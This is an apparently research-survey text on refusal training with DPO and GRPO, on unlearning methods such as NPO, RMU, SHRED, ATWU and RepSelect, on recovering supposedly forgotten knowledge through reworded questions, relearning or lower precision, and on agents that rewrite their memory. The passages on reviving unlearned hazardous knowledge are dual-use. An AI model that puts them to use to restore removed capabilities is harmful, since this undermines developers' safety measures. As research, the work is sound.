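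Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. In over 70% of the preference pairs, both answers were refusals, so the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and that probability moved to compliant answers instead.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the preferred answer also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less.

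Researchers have since found the same problem in reinforcement learning. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that correct answers often gain little probability under GRPO, or even lose some. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that, in agents that use search tools, the effect is worse when the wrong answers are unlikely or resemble correct ones. Several remedies make the penalty gentler or more precise. *ResRL* (2026), for instance, compares the internal vectors of correct and wrong answers and reduces the penalty on what they share.

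Avoiding similar pairs altogether would discard useful training examples. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, because models learn more from near misses than from random errors. The same difficulty would arise in training a model to stop following a particular cue. The obvious training pair would be two answers that are alike except that one follows the cue, and such pairs are likely to be among the most prone to displacement.

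### What reinforcement learning leaves alone

Penalties might still be attractive for selective forgetting if they preserved everything else. Reinforcement learning does preserve other skills well. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on one task and measured how far their accuracy dropped on others, including mathematics and the handling of unsafe requests. The table gives the drops for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points, with negative values showing slight improvements.

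| Trained task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Qwen2.5-7B lost less under fine-tuning, between 6 and 29 points, and almost nothing under GRPO. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' experiments on distractors, where fine-tuning hurt the Qwen models and reinforcement learning did not.

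Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the training answers. In reinforcement learning they come from the model itself, as it currently is, whereas the fine-tuning answers came from a larger model. A toy simulation illustrates why this could matter. The researchers represented a model as two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Imitating outside examples of the new task drew probability away from the old curve. Learning from the model's own samples moved the second curve into place and left the first almost untouched. (With only one curve, imitation forgot slightly less, so the argument depends on the model having separate room for the new task.)

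They also ruled out two other explanations. Removing the usual penalty for drifting from the original model made little difference in most cases, and models trained with a simpler algorithm than GRPO learned less but forgot about as little. Fine-tuning models on their own correct answers, regenerated for each pass through the data, caused little or no forgetting, even though it didn't penalise wrong answers. The protection therefore comes from training on the model's own answers, not from penalising wrong ones.

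This explanation applies to harmful correlations as well as useful knowledge. If training on a model's own answers preserves its knowledge of history because history hardly affects those answers, it should also preserve a spurious correlation that hardly affects them. This is an inference, since Chen and colleagues measured only abilities that a developer would want to keep.

### The cue or the error

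The film reviews from the discussion of pretraining can be used to calculate when a penalty changes the weight on the cue, which is the studio's name. The ideal predictor gives one weight to the description and another to the studio's name. Suppose it samples verdicts from its predicted probabilities and is penalised for wrong guesses. A penalty lowers the studio's weight if the studio pointed to the wrong verdict and raises it if the studio pointed to the right one.

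On the original reviews, where the studio is right 80% of the time, the downward pushes exceed the upward ones by only 8%. On reviews from the new website, where the studio's name is random, they are more than four times as large. So penalties can weaken the cue itself, but only if the training examples include cases where following it leads to mistakes. Penalties do very little for a developer who has only the original reviews and doesn't know that the studio's name is unreliable.

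This small predictor has a single weight for the studio, so every penalty affects how it uses the name in all reviews. A large network can correct individual mistakes without changing the general tendency. *ANCORA* (2026) argues from the mathematics of GRPO that this is a real risk. Each step uses only a handful of samples, so the penalty concentrates on the few wrong outputs among them, and the model learns to avoid those outputs instead of the whole class of answer. The transfer that Xu and colleagues measured is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, since a model that had only learned to avoid particular programs wouldn't have improved on unfamiliar problems.

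Training may also suppress a tendency without removing it. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research, including a case study of DPO and toxic language, which suggests that behaviours a model has apparently lost can return after a little retraining. Similarly, the small transformer stopped producing French long before it lost its representation of French.

The evidence suggests that penalising outputs reliably makes the penalised errors rarer and can reduce related errors that nobody penalised. It weakens a model's reliance on the underlying cue only when that cue keeps causing mistakes in training, and it probably leaves much of the mechanism for using the cue intact. The experiments on wrong answers measured success rates, not reliance on a known cue, so they can't show how far that reliance falls. To find out, researchers could plant a cue that works in most training problems, penalise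 the errors it causes, and then reverse it. A penalty doesn't identify why an answer was wrong, whereas a reward for deleting an outdated address from the context would at least act on the cue directly.

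## Unlearning chosen facts and correlations

A penalty for a wrong answer leaves open what the model should stop relying on. In unlearning, the developer specifies this in advance by choosing a forget set $D_f$ and a retain set $D_r$. As Xu, Qu and colleagues explain in *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), most methods then train the weights $\theta$ to minimise a joint objective,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\ell_f(y \mid x;\theta)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\left[\ell_r(y \mid x;\theta)\right],$$

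where $x$ is a question and $y$ its answer. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary next-token loss, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss $\ell_f$.

Researchers often test unlearning methods on TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark of 4,000 question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, with 20 pairs for each. They first fine-tune a model on all the pairs, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, fine-tuning a second copy on only the remaining ones shows how a model answers without training on the facts to be forgotten.

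### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Gradient ascent uses $\ell_f = \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, so minimising the loss makes the answer less likely. This is the same update that penalises a wrong answer, except that here the answer is correct.

Gradient ascent has no natural end, because $\log p$ keeps falling as a token's probability $p$ approaches zero. The push on the token's own score is proportional to $1-p$, so it gets stronger as the token becomes less likely. The damage soon spreads to other knowledge. *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting* (Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) found that with gradient ascent alone, the overlap between a model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.39 to 0.01 for the forgotten TOFU authors. A measure of the model's preference for true answers about the retained authors also fell, from 0.46 to 0.10.

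Adding the retain loss raised that score back to 0.39. This combination, called gradient difference, can still break the model's output on the forget set. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) asked a model trained this way for a forgotten author's date of birth, and it repeated a Cyrillic token about sixty times.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows the push down. Let $r$ be the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The forget loss is

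$$\ell_f = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right),$$

and its gradient is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. This factor is 1 at the start, when $r = 1$. If every token of a 20-token answer becomes ten times less likely, $r$ is $10^{-20}$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the factor drops to 0.02. NPO therefore nearly stops where gradient ascent would speed up, which makes collapse less likely. Its weakness is that it stops once this particular answer has become improbable, whether or not the model still holds the fact. That is how a decoder could still find the year of Elton John's stag party in a model that no longer gave it.

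Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the activations instead of the output. At a chosen layer, it pulls the vectors $z_1,\dots,z_m$ for the forget-set tokens towards one random target $cu$, where $u$ is a fixed direction and $c$ a chosen length. On the retain set, it keeps the vectors close to those of the original model. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split the forget loss into two parts,

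$$\frac{1}{md}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert z_j - cu\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{d}\lVert \bar z - cu\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{md}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert z_j - \bar z\rVert^2,$$

where $\bar z$ is the average vector and $d$ its number of entries. The first part moves the average to the target, and the second squeezes all the vectors together.

RMU is imprecise because it squeezes different vectors toward the same target. One invented author in TOFU has a father who is a florist and a mother who is a game developer. If every vector reaches the target, the later layers receive the same input for both parents and have to give the same answer. This may also explain why Peng and colleagues' models could not use a fact supplied in the prompt after RMU was applied.

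### Which words carry the fact

In their basic form, all three methods treat every token of an answer alike. Xu, Qu and colleagues give the example "Stephen King's first published novel is Carrie." If the possessive counts as a token, the sentence has eight, and only "Carrie" carries the fact. The other seven terms in the forget loss lower the probability of words like "novel" and "is", which the model needs in other contexts.

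Unlearning should remove the link between the question and the title, not the word "Carrie" itself, which is also a common first name. Xu, Qu and colleagues define this link as the model's probabilities at the position where the title begins. They found that a model is much less certain at such positions when it never learned the fact, so a model that had really forgotten *Carrie* should spread its probability over many titles.

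Selective Unlearning, Wan and colleagues' method, uses two assistant models to find the important tokens. The assistants can be language models or simple tables of word sequences, with one trained, for example, on all the data and the other only on the retain set. The method selects a token if the assistants' probabilities for it differ by more than a threshold. The first assistant might give "Carrie" a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.02, while both give "is" about 0.95. The method then applies gradient ascent to "Carrie" and the two tokens on either side, to remove the whole phrase, and trains normally on the retain set.

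On TOFU, the version with language-model assistants cut the overlap on forgotten authors to 0.01 and scored 0.48 on retained authors, compared with 0.39 for gradient difference. Choosing tokens therefore repaired much of the damage from gradient ascent, but NPO with the same retain loss also scored 0.48 without choosing tokens. On a benchmark of news articles, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.55 to 0.19 with language-model assistants and to 0.20 with tables, barely above gradient difference's 0.17.

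Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, get the token weights from the joint objective itself. Their criterion is whether the model could lose a token and still do as well as possible on the retain set. It can't lose "is" after "novel", because too many retained sentences need it, but it can probably lose "Carrie" after this particular question. Testing each token separately would mean a full training run for each, so their method, ATWU, learns a weight

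$$z_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t)$$

for every token, where $h_t$ is the model's internal vector at that token, $w$ is a learned direction and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training alternates between updating the model with the weights $z_t$ fixed and updating $w$ with the model fixed. A further penalty keeps the average weight near a chosen budget, since the method could otherwise select everything or nothing.

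They prove that if the two kinds of token separate cleanly and the budget matches the true share of fact-carrying tokens, the best solution to the underlying problem selects exactly those tokens. In real sentences, the two kinds separate less cleanly. On TOFU, the method scored a fact-carrying token above one of the other kind 75% of the time, compared with 68% for the best competing method and 50% for chance.

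ATWU also replaces gradient ascent with a saturated loss, $p^\beta \log p$. The loss is lowest at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$, so minimizing it does not push the probability below that value. The table shows how much the choice of loss matters for a 1-billion-parameter model trained to forget 20 TOFU authors. Both columns give percentage reductions in an AI judge's scores, and the forgetting score uses the worst case across several paraphrases of each question.

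| Choice of tokens | Forget loss | Forgotten | Lost from retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Unlearning, word-sequence tables | Gradient ascent | 55.4 | 15.8 |
| Selective Unlearning, language models | Gradient ascent | 31.3 | 4.1 |
| None | Saturated | 50.0 | 8.5 |
| Correct labels | Gradient ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 |
| Correct labels | Saturated | 90.2 | 3.9 |
| ATWU | Saturated, adjusted by token weight | 84.4 | 6.3 |

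Labels marking exactly which tokens to forget hardly helped when the loss was plain gradient ascent, but with the saturated loss they nearly doubled the forgetting and halved the damage. Selective forgetting therefore depends on knowing when to stop training against a token as well as which tokens to target.

On an 8-billion-parameter model, ATWU removed 95.2% of the targeted knowledge and 3.5% of the knowledge meant to be kept, compared with 48.0% and 5.0% for NPO. ATWU was much less selective on real public figures, whom the model had learned about in pretraining, removing 81.4% of the targeted knowledge and 22.7% of the knowledge meant to be kept.

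Hu and colleagues' method, SHRED, does not use a retain set. It runs the original model once over each forget-set text and ranks the tokens by probability. By default, it selects the less predictable half for forgetting, on the reasoning that names and dates are harder to predict than grammar even in a memorised text. At each of these positions, SHRED sets the memorised token's probability to zero and rescales the rest. If the model gave "Carrie" 0.9, "Salem" 0.06 and everything else 0.04, the new target gives them 0, 0.6 and 0.4. At all other positions, the target is the original model's own prediction, which serves the purpose of a retain set. SHRED then trains the model to match these targets.

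This gives training a fixed endpoint and specifies where the freed probability should go. But half the tokens is far more than the one in eight that carry the fact. In Yüce and colleagues' comparison, a similar rule that selects improbable tokens found the right ones only slightly better than chance.

After SHRED, the average probability of a correct answer about the forgotten TOFU authors was 0.055, against 0.294 after NPO. SHRED also had a higher overall score for retained abilities (0.637 against 0.557), despite a substantial loss on the retained authors. The probability of a correct answer about them was 0.74 after SHRED, against 0.99 for a model trained only on those authors. Better recall of real authors and world facts, which fine-tuning on TOFU had suppressed, made up for this loss.

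The sample answers also suggest that forgetting was incomplete. One author's date of birth was 9 June 1951. A model not trained on this author answered 12 August 1971, whereas the models unlearned with NPO and SHRED answered 17 April 1951 and 25 March 1951. Hu and colleagues count both of these answers as forgotten, although both have the right year. This is only one question, but a score for reproducing the whole answer would easily miss a partly correct one.

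Yüce and colleagues didn't test SHRED, and Hu and colleagues tested neither of the other two, so there is no direct comparison of all three. Comparing scores across papers is unreliable because they depend heavily on tuning. For example, once Yüce and colleagues had tuned RMU properly, it came third in their main TOFU comparison, not far behind ATWU, but in Hu and colleagues' main results it made models forget almost nothing.

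### Rewording the question

Microsoft Research's blog post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (30 November 2026) distinguishes information that looks forgotten from information that is hard to recover. In the study behind it, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues fine-tuned a single model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on TOFU and then applied six unlearning methods to it.

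Two of the methods add material to the prompt without changing the weights. They scored poorly on the standard test, and below 0.01 out of 1 when the model had to forget 20 authors. The other four methods, which change the weights, are NPO, a simplified version of it called SimNPO, RMU, and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. The researchers used each of these four to make a model forget two authors, then asked the model the 40 forgotten questions again in eight reworded forms.

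| Method | Standard score | Answers recovered by rewording |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The standard score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the two authors. A score of 0.999 means the test found no difference between the models, not that 99.9% of the knowledge is gone. With only 40 questions, the test could easily miss a difference.

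The recovery rates have problems too. A language model judged each reply on a scale from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. In one case, the model replied that an author's father was an architect and the mother a journalist. The correct answer was a florist and a game developer, but the judge gave the reply 0.739. One of the researchers checked ten replies without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with its verdict on seven. Two of the three disagreements were wrong answers that the judge had counted as leaks.

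Gupta and colleagues also report that the judge's scores correlate closely with word overlap ($r = 0.924$). This gives only limited support for the judge's reliability, because a wrong answer phrased like the right one shares most of its words.

The most important missing control is a model that never saw the two authors. The unaltered model gives an upper limit of 87.5%, but without a lower limit we can't tell how many of the "recovered" answers are lucky guesses or false alarms. Some would be easy to guess, such as the study's prominent example that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Rewordings that failed also got further attempts, which made a chance success more likely.

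Still, guessing can't explain all of the results. One unlearned model correctly replied that the same author had won the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize. Another reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how a second author's parents had influenced his writing. The study is convincing evidence that facts can still be recovered from a model with a near-perfect standard score, but not that three quarters of the facts survived.

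Rewording the questions also doesn't always work. Recovery varied from 45% to 95% depending on the method and the form of the question. When the researchers merely translated the questions into seven other languages, only 33 of 1,116 replies (3%) counted as leaks. That rate is not directly comparable with the recovery rates, because the translation test counted leaks by word overlap instead of using the judge, and may have missed correct answers in other languages, particularly those in other scripts.

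*Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" and treats such recoveries as evidence of suppression. It adds that storing a model's weights at lower precision, a routine way to save memory, can also bring back supposedly forgotten knowledge.

### Training the knowledge back in

Anyone who has the weights can go beyond rewording and fine-tune the model again. Some of the rebound in the relearning tests described earlier was new learning. To measure how much, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models for 200 steps on 40 of the 400 forgotten TOFU questions, and did the same to a model that had never been trained on those authors.

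The average probability of a correct answer rose by 0.05 in the control model, which had never seen them. It rose by 0.15 after SHRED, three times as much as in the control, and by 0.47 after NPO and 0.67 after RMU. So new learning explains only a small part of the rebound, and most of what NPO and RMU had suppressed was still in the weights.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, offer an explanation for why relearning is so easy. They looked at the directions along which a model's activations vary most on the forget set. For texts about biological hazards, the strongest directions encoded common English words and general terms such as "virus", which also appear in harmless texts. Details specific to the forget set were mostly in the weaker directions.

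They then measured how much of each weight change fell along the 50 strongest directions, as a share of the change along all the directions they analysed. The share was between 33% and 41% for ordinary unlearning methods and 34% for a model relearning the material. Unlearning and relearning therefore largely alter the same shared directions, so relearning can readily undo unlearning.

RepSelect weakens these directions before each unlearning update. If $a$ is an activation vector, $v_1,\dots,v_k$ are the strongest directions and $\lambda_i$ measures the strength of each, the method replaces $a$ with

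$$a' = a - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1 - \frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)(a \cdot v_i)\,v_i.$$

A direction ten times as strong as the weakest of the $k$ keeps a tenth of its contribution. The method does the same to the gradients that flow back from the output. Only about 6% of RepSelect's weight change fell along the 50 strongest directions. Like the curvature edit that removed memorised passages, RepSelect avoids changing what many texts share.

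Sondej and colleagues avoided TOFU because tests on newly inserted facts may overestimate how well unlearning resists relearning. They instead used hazardous knowledge, facts about real people, and tendencies such as flattery, which the models already had. They kept the relearning examples separate from the test questions. They compared RepSelect with five other methods on five datasets and three models, and in all 15 combinations it left the answers less likely after relearning than any competitor did. The reduction was 4 to 40 times that of the best competitor.

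Those multiples are large partly because NPO and RMU barely reduced hazardous knowledge within the limit set for every method. Each had to stop once it had changed the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text by a small fixed amount.

In absolute terms, RepSelect worked far better on knowledge than on tendencies. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probability of correct answers about biological hazards was 0.017 after unlearning and only 0.033 after relearning. For abusive replies about animals, the probability per token rose from 0.128 to 0.178 after relearning, which Sondej and colleagues put at about 13% below the original. They point out that over 50 tokens this compounds to a thousandth of the original probability. But that figure applies to one exact reply, and a model can phrase abuse in many ways, so the chance of getting any abusive reply may have fallen much less.

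### How the model first learned the fact

Unlearning also depends on the text the model learned from. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri fine-tuned three models on the same invented facts in different wordings (*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, ICLR 2026). They then tried to remove some of the facts with gradient ascent, and with a method that trains a copy of the model to overfit those facts and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model.

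For each model, they varied the strength of unlearning and plotted forgetting against retention. An area of 0.5 under this curve means that the model lost the chosen facts and the other facts at the same rate.

A fact was harder to remove if the model had learned it from three paraphrases instead of one text. Removal was easier if only the retained facts had paraphrases. When every fact had paraphrases, unlearning improved overall, despite these opposing effects. Wu and colleagues suggest that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more organised way, which fits the earlier finding that indirect references produce more usable knowledge than plain statements. However, they didn't test this explanation by examining the models' internals. Each paraphrased fact also appeared in three texts instead of one, so repetition may account for some of the effect.

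Mixing facts together had the larger effect. When the models had learned from paragraphs that combined facts to forget with facts to keep, the area was close to 0.5 in nearly all cases, compared with around 0.6 or more when each text contained one fact. Removing whole paragraphs worked better, as did removing single facts when each had its own sentence.

Real documents are much more like the difficult case. A Wikipedia biography might mention someone's birthplace, children and career in two sentences, and the person may want only the children removed. TOFU keeps each fact in its own question and answer, so its results probably overstate how well unlearning would handle requests like this. Wu and colleagues studied only fine-tuning, and it is still unknown whether facts from pretraining behave the same way.

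### Unlearning a correlation

Unlearning can target spurious correlations as well as facts. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces PURGE, which applies unlearning to models that answer questions about images. If most surfboards in the training photographs are on beaches, such a model may report a surfboard on an empty beach.

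The most successful version, PURGE-M, sorts images by whether they contain the object and whether they contain the misleading background. Beaches without surfboards go into the forget set, and surfboards away from the beach go into the retain set. Both sets pair the question "Is there a surfboard in the image?" with the label "yes". NPO lowers the probability of "yes" on the forget set, while ordinary training preserves it on the retain set. This aims to remove the model's reliance on the background, because nothing else in the forget-set images suggests a surfboard.

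PURGE clearly reduced errors on unseen images. The researchers trained on about 16,000 examples from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and tested on held-out COCO images. When LLaVA-1.6, one of three large models in the study, described these images, 23.6% of the objects it mentioned were not there. PURGE-M reduced this to 6.6%. On images that showed an object's usual surroundings without the object, the original model wrongly reported the object in 56–65% of cases, and the PURGE versions did so in 12–23%.

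The model showed little sign of having simply become reluctant to say "yes". On 4,000 questions about whether an object was present, PURGE-M corrected 940 of the model's mistakes and introduced 12 new ones.

The training examples covered all 80 of COCO's object categories, so it is unclear whether the benefit extends to unseen objects. Accuracy on MM-SpuBench, a separate benchmark of misleading visual cues, rose from 59.7% to 71.9% (78.3% in another analysis in the same paper). This suggests some transfer beyond COCO but doesn't separate familiar objects from new ones.

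It is also uncertain how much unlearning contributed. The question has only two answers, so lowering the probability of "yes" amounts to raising that of "no", and the training closely resembles ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers. The main comparison for the large models is with the original models, which had no extra training.

A smaller experiment does include ordinary fine-tuning. It tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on photographs of land birds and water birds whose backgrounds can mislead. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 44.9% for the original model, 77.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 79.6% with PURGE-M, so suitable training data accounted for most of the gain. But average accuracy was 90.9% with PURGE-M and 81.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, so unlearning seems to have preserved more of what the model could already do.

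The closest text-only methods weaken the association between a context and what follows it, but they target facts or memorised text rather than misleading cues. Xu, Qu and colleagues use reinforcement learning that gives fact-carrying tokens a reward of −1. Shkabrii and colleagues developed PINT, which trains the model to make its final vectors on the forget set as close to statistically independent of the following tokens as possible. They prove that this limits how many of those tokens the model can reproduce beyond what it could guess from their frequency. Unlike RMU, PINT doesn't require the vectors to become identical, so the model can still give different answers for the florist and the game developer. Across eight tests, PINT had the best average trade-off between forgetting and retained ability.

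Full independence would be too strong a remedy for a misleading cue, because it would also remove the useful predictors. A text version of PURGE for the film reviews could instead use a forget set of reviews that name the studio but don't describe the film, and a retain set of reviews that describe the film but don't name the studio. Training would make the model less likely to give the verdict that the studio's name suggests. As in the beach example, the developer would first have to know that the studio's name was the problem.

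## Training models to delete from their own context and memory

A model that has learned to ignore a distractor in its context must keep ignoring it at every later token. Removing the distractor avoids this. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps, can write notes as it goes and continue from the notes alone. Text left out of the notes then cannot interfere with later answers.

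The drawback is that a model can't recover a sentence it deletes by mistake, whereas it can still attend at the next token to one it wrongly ignored. Deletion therefore helps only if the model is good at choosing what to delete. In 2025, three research teams used reinforcement learning to teach models to make this choice.

### One step of an agent that rewrites its memory

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest of the three systems. It reads a long document in passages of up to 5,000 tokens. At each step, the prompt contains a question, a memory of up to 1,024 tokens and the next passage. The model writes a new memory, and the program then builds a fresh prompt from the question, the new memory and the following passage, leaving out the old memory and the passage the model has just read.

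In one example, the question was where in New York the director of the romantic comedy *Big Stone Gap* is based. The first passage mentioned Ghost, a Swedish songwriting team based in New York City, and the model saved this as possibly relevant. The second passage contained nothing useful, so the model copied its memory unchanged. The third passage named the director, Adriana Trigiani, and said that she lives in Greenwich Village. The model added both facts and later answered correctly, but it never deleted the note about Ghost.

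Deleting text from the prompt is a more thorough way to forget it than anything attention can achieve, because a deleted token gets no weight at all. The model computes its activations afresh from the new prompt, so a probe of them would find no trace of the deleted text either, unless the new memory revealed it. The method doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't remove facts learned in training.

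### How credit reaches an early deletion

MemAgent's reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Whether the model can answer correctly depends on how it rewrote its memory much earlier, so training has to assign credit for the final reward to those rewrites.

For each question, the model makes 16 attempts. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_{16}),$$

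and training applies this number to every token of every rewrite in that attempt. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose 8 of the 16 attempts keep the director's name after the third passage, and only 4 of those 8 answer correctly, while all 8 attempts that drop the name answer wrongly. The mean reward is 0.25, so correct attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. The rewrites that kept the name receive an average advantage of 0.25, and those that dropped it receive −0.25. Training therefore favours keeping the name, although nobody labelled it as important.

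The method is imprecise, because a pointless note about Ghost in a successful attempt also receives 0.75. Such errors average out over many attempts, but more slowly when there are more rewrites. Most of the training documents had about 28,000 tokens, so each needed only about six rewrites.

The memory limit forces the model to leave things out, and this reward only influences which things. Removing clutter increases the reward only if the clutter would have crowded out something useful, which may seldom happen within six passages.

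### From 60,000 tokens to 3.5 million

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, mainly on HotpotQA, a set of questions that typically require two facts from Wikipedia. They mixed the relevant articles with irrelevant ones and left out questions that a model could answer without the text even before this training. A second stage of training added harder questions with documents of up to 60,000 tokens.

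They then tested the models on new questions of the same kind, with much longer documents. The table gives accuracy in per cent for 14-billion-parameter models. "Retrieval" means an ordinary Qwen2.5 model given only the eight articles that best match the question.

| Length in tokens | 7,000 | 112,000 | 896,000 | 3.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | 80.5 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 71.1 |
| Retrieval | 78.1 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 64.8 |
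| Qwen2.5 with a million-token window | 60.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | – |

MemAgent lost only about nine points when the text became 500 times longer. The position of the key facts in the text also made little difference. Performance collapsed for the model that had the whole text in its context.

Retrieval, which deletes nothing, came close to MemAgent at most context lengths. Out of 128 questions at each length, MemAgent answered two more correctly at 896,000 tokens and eight more at 3.5 million. Learned deletion may account for only part of this gap, because the retrieval model had no training on this type of question.

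On LongBench, a collection of shorter but denser texts that includes novels and research papers, the 14-billion-parameter MemAgent averaged 51.0. Yu and colleagues report 39.4 for the best retrieval setting, but they seem to have divided the total for five datasets by six. Dividing by five gives 47.3. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, MemAgent's advantage is still large, at 48.2 against 36.7.

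Without training, a model using the same memory procedure got much worse as documents grew longer, and on LongBench the procedure hardly helped or even made results worse. Training on questions also slightly raised the larger model's scores for summarising government reports and meetings, a task it had not been trained on. These scores measure how much of a reference summary the model reproduces, which can favour longer summaries.

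Two failures show that the model had learned to save possible answers but not to delete enough of the others. In one, it was asked where Sachin Warrier's former employer has its headquarters. Before identifying the employer, it filled its memory with the headquarters of pizza chains, a car parts maker and other companies. When it reached the right company, Tata Consultancy Services, it added the entry at the end of the full memory, and the memory limit cut the entry off before the word "Mumbai".

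The other question asked for the younger brother of a guest star in a cartoon episode. The model read that Brian Doyle-Murray is Bill Murray's older brother and judged this irrelevant. About 70 passages later, it read that Doyle-Murray was a guest star. The model had the question all along, but that wasn't enough to predict which facts would matter.

### One compact state

*MEM1* (Zhou, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to an agent that searches for information. At each turn, the model writes an internal state, which combines its reasoning with the information it is keeping, and then a search query or an answer. After the search results arrive, the model merges them with the old state into a new one, and the program deletes all the earlier material except the original task.

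The reward again depends only on correct final answers. Zhou and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which assigns credit more finely than MemAgent's method. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the final reward from the current context. If its prediction falls from 0.6 before a rewrite to 0.2 afterwards, the rewrite probably lost something important, and training makes such rewrites less likely. The critic receives only what the model had in context at that point, so it has to detect that information is missing without having access to it.

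The researchers combined questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions to create longer tasks. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two-question tasks and tested it on tasks with up to 16 questions. They report the average number of correct answers per task, which the table converts to the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Questions per task | 2 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEM1, 7B | 35 | 23 | 12 |
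| Qwen2.5-14B, full history | 37 | 19 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEM1's procedure without training | 13 | 12 | 2 |

With 16 questions, the larger model's score collapsed. MEM1 scored 3.5 times as high, and its context reached only about a quarter of the length. But it answered only about 2 of the 16 questions, a lower accuracy than on shorter tasks. Forgetting was probably not the only reason for the low score, because the test allowed at most 20 turns, barely one search per question.

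Deleting the history slightly lowered accuracy on single questions answered from Wikipedia. MEM1 gave exactly the right answer 40.5% of the time, compared with 44.5% for Search-R1, an agent that keeps everything and was trained on single questions. On the open web, where it had not been trained, MEM1 scored 39.7%, slightly ahead of another agent that keeps its history. A separate version trained on a simulated shop matched the best competing agent, which was nearly twice its size, while using about a third as much context.

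### Choosing when to delete

*Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes deletion an explicit choice. A model called the memory manager reads a conversation turn by turn and keeps a list of facts outside the context. For each new piece of information, it can add an entry, update one, delete one or do nothing. When a question comes later, a second model receives 60 entries that resemble it, picks out the useful ones and answers.

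The researchers trained the manager by freezing the answering model and rewarding the manager whenever the answer exactly matched the correct one. Each training example contains one turn of dialogue, a memory built from the turns before it, and questions linked to that turn. The reward therefore comes soon after the decision, which makes it easier than in MemAgent to tell which decisions contributed to it. But a harmful deletion may go unpenalized if the lost entry mattered only for questions about other turns.

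The data came from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long, multi-session conversations. Training used only 152 questions, and the test used 1,307. The table shows the percentage of answers that an AI judge accepted. Mem0 is an existing system in which an untrained model chooses among the same four operations.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 45.7 | 53.3 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-5's choices and answers | 58.8 | 61.1 |
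| Memory-R1 with PPO | 57.5 | 59.5 |
| Memory-R1 with GRPO | 62.7 | 61.5 |

Imitating a stronger model worked nearly as well as the best reinforcement learning, and better than PPO. But a version of MEM1 that imitated GPT-4o did much worse on single questions than one trained with reinforcement learning (30.2% against 40.5%). So it is unclear whether models need rewards to learn deletion or whether good examples are enough.

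Yan and colleagues give two examples in which the manager learned to delete less. In the first, a man said that he had adopted a dog named Buddy, and later that he had adopted another named Scout. The untrained manager treated the second statement as a contradiction and deleted the entry about Buddy, while the trained one changed the entry to include both dogs. In the second, a woman who loved turtles mentioned that she was allergic to them. The untrained manager deleted the fact that she loved turtles, and the trained one kept both facts.

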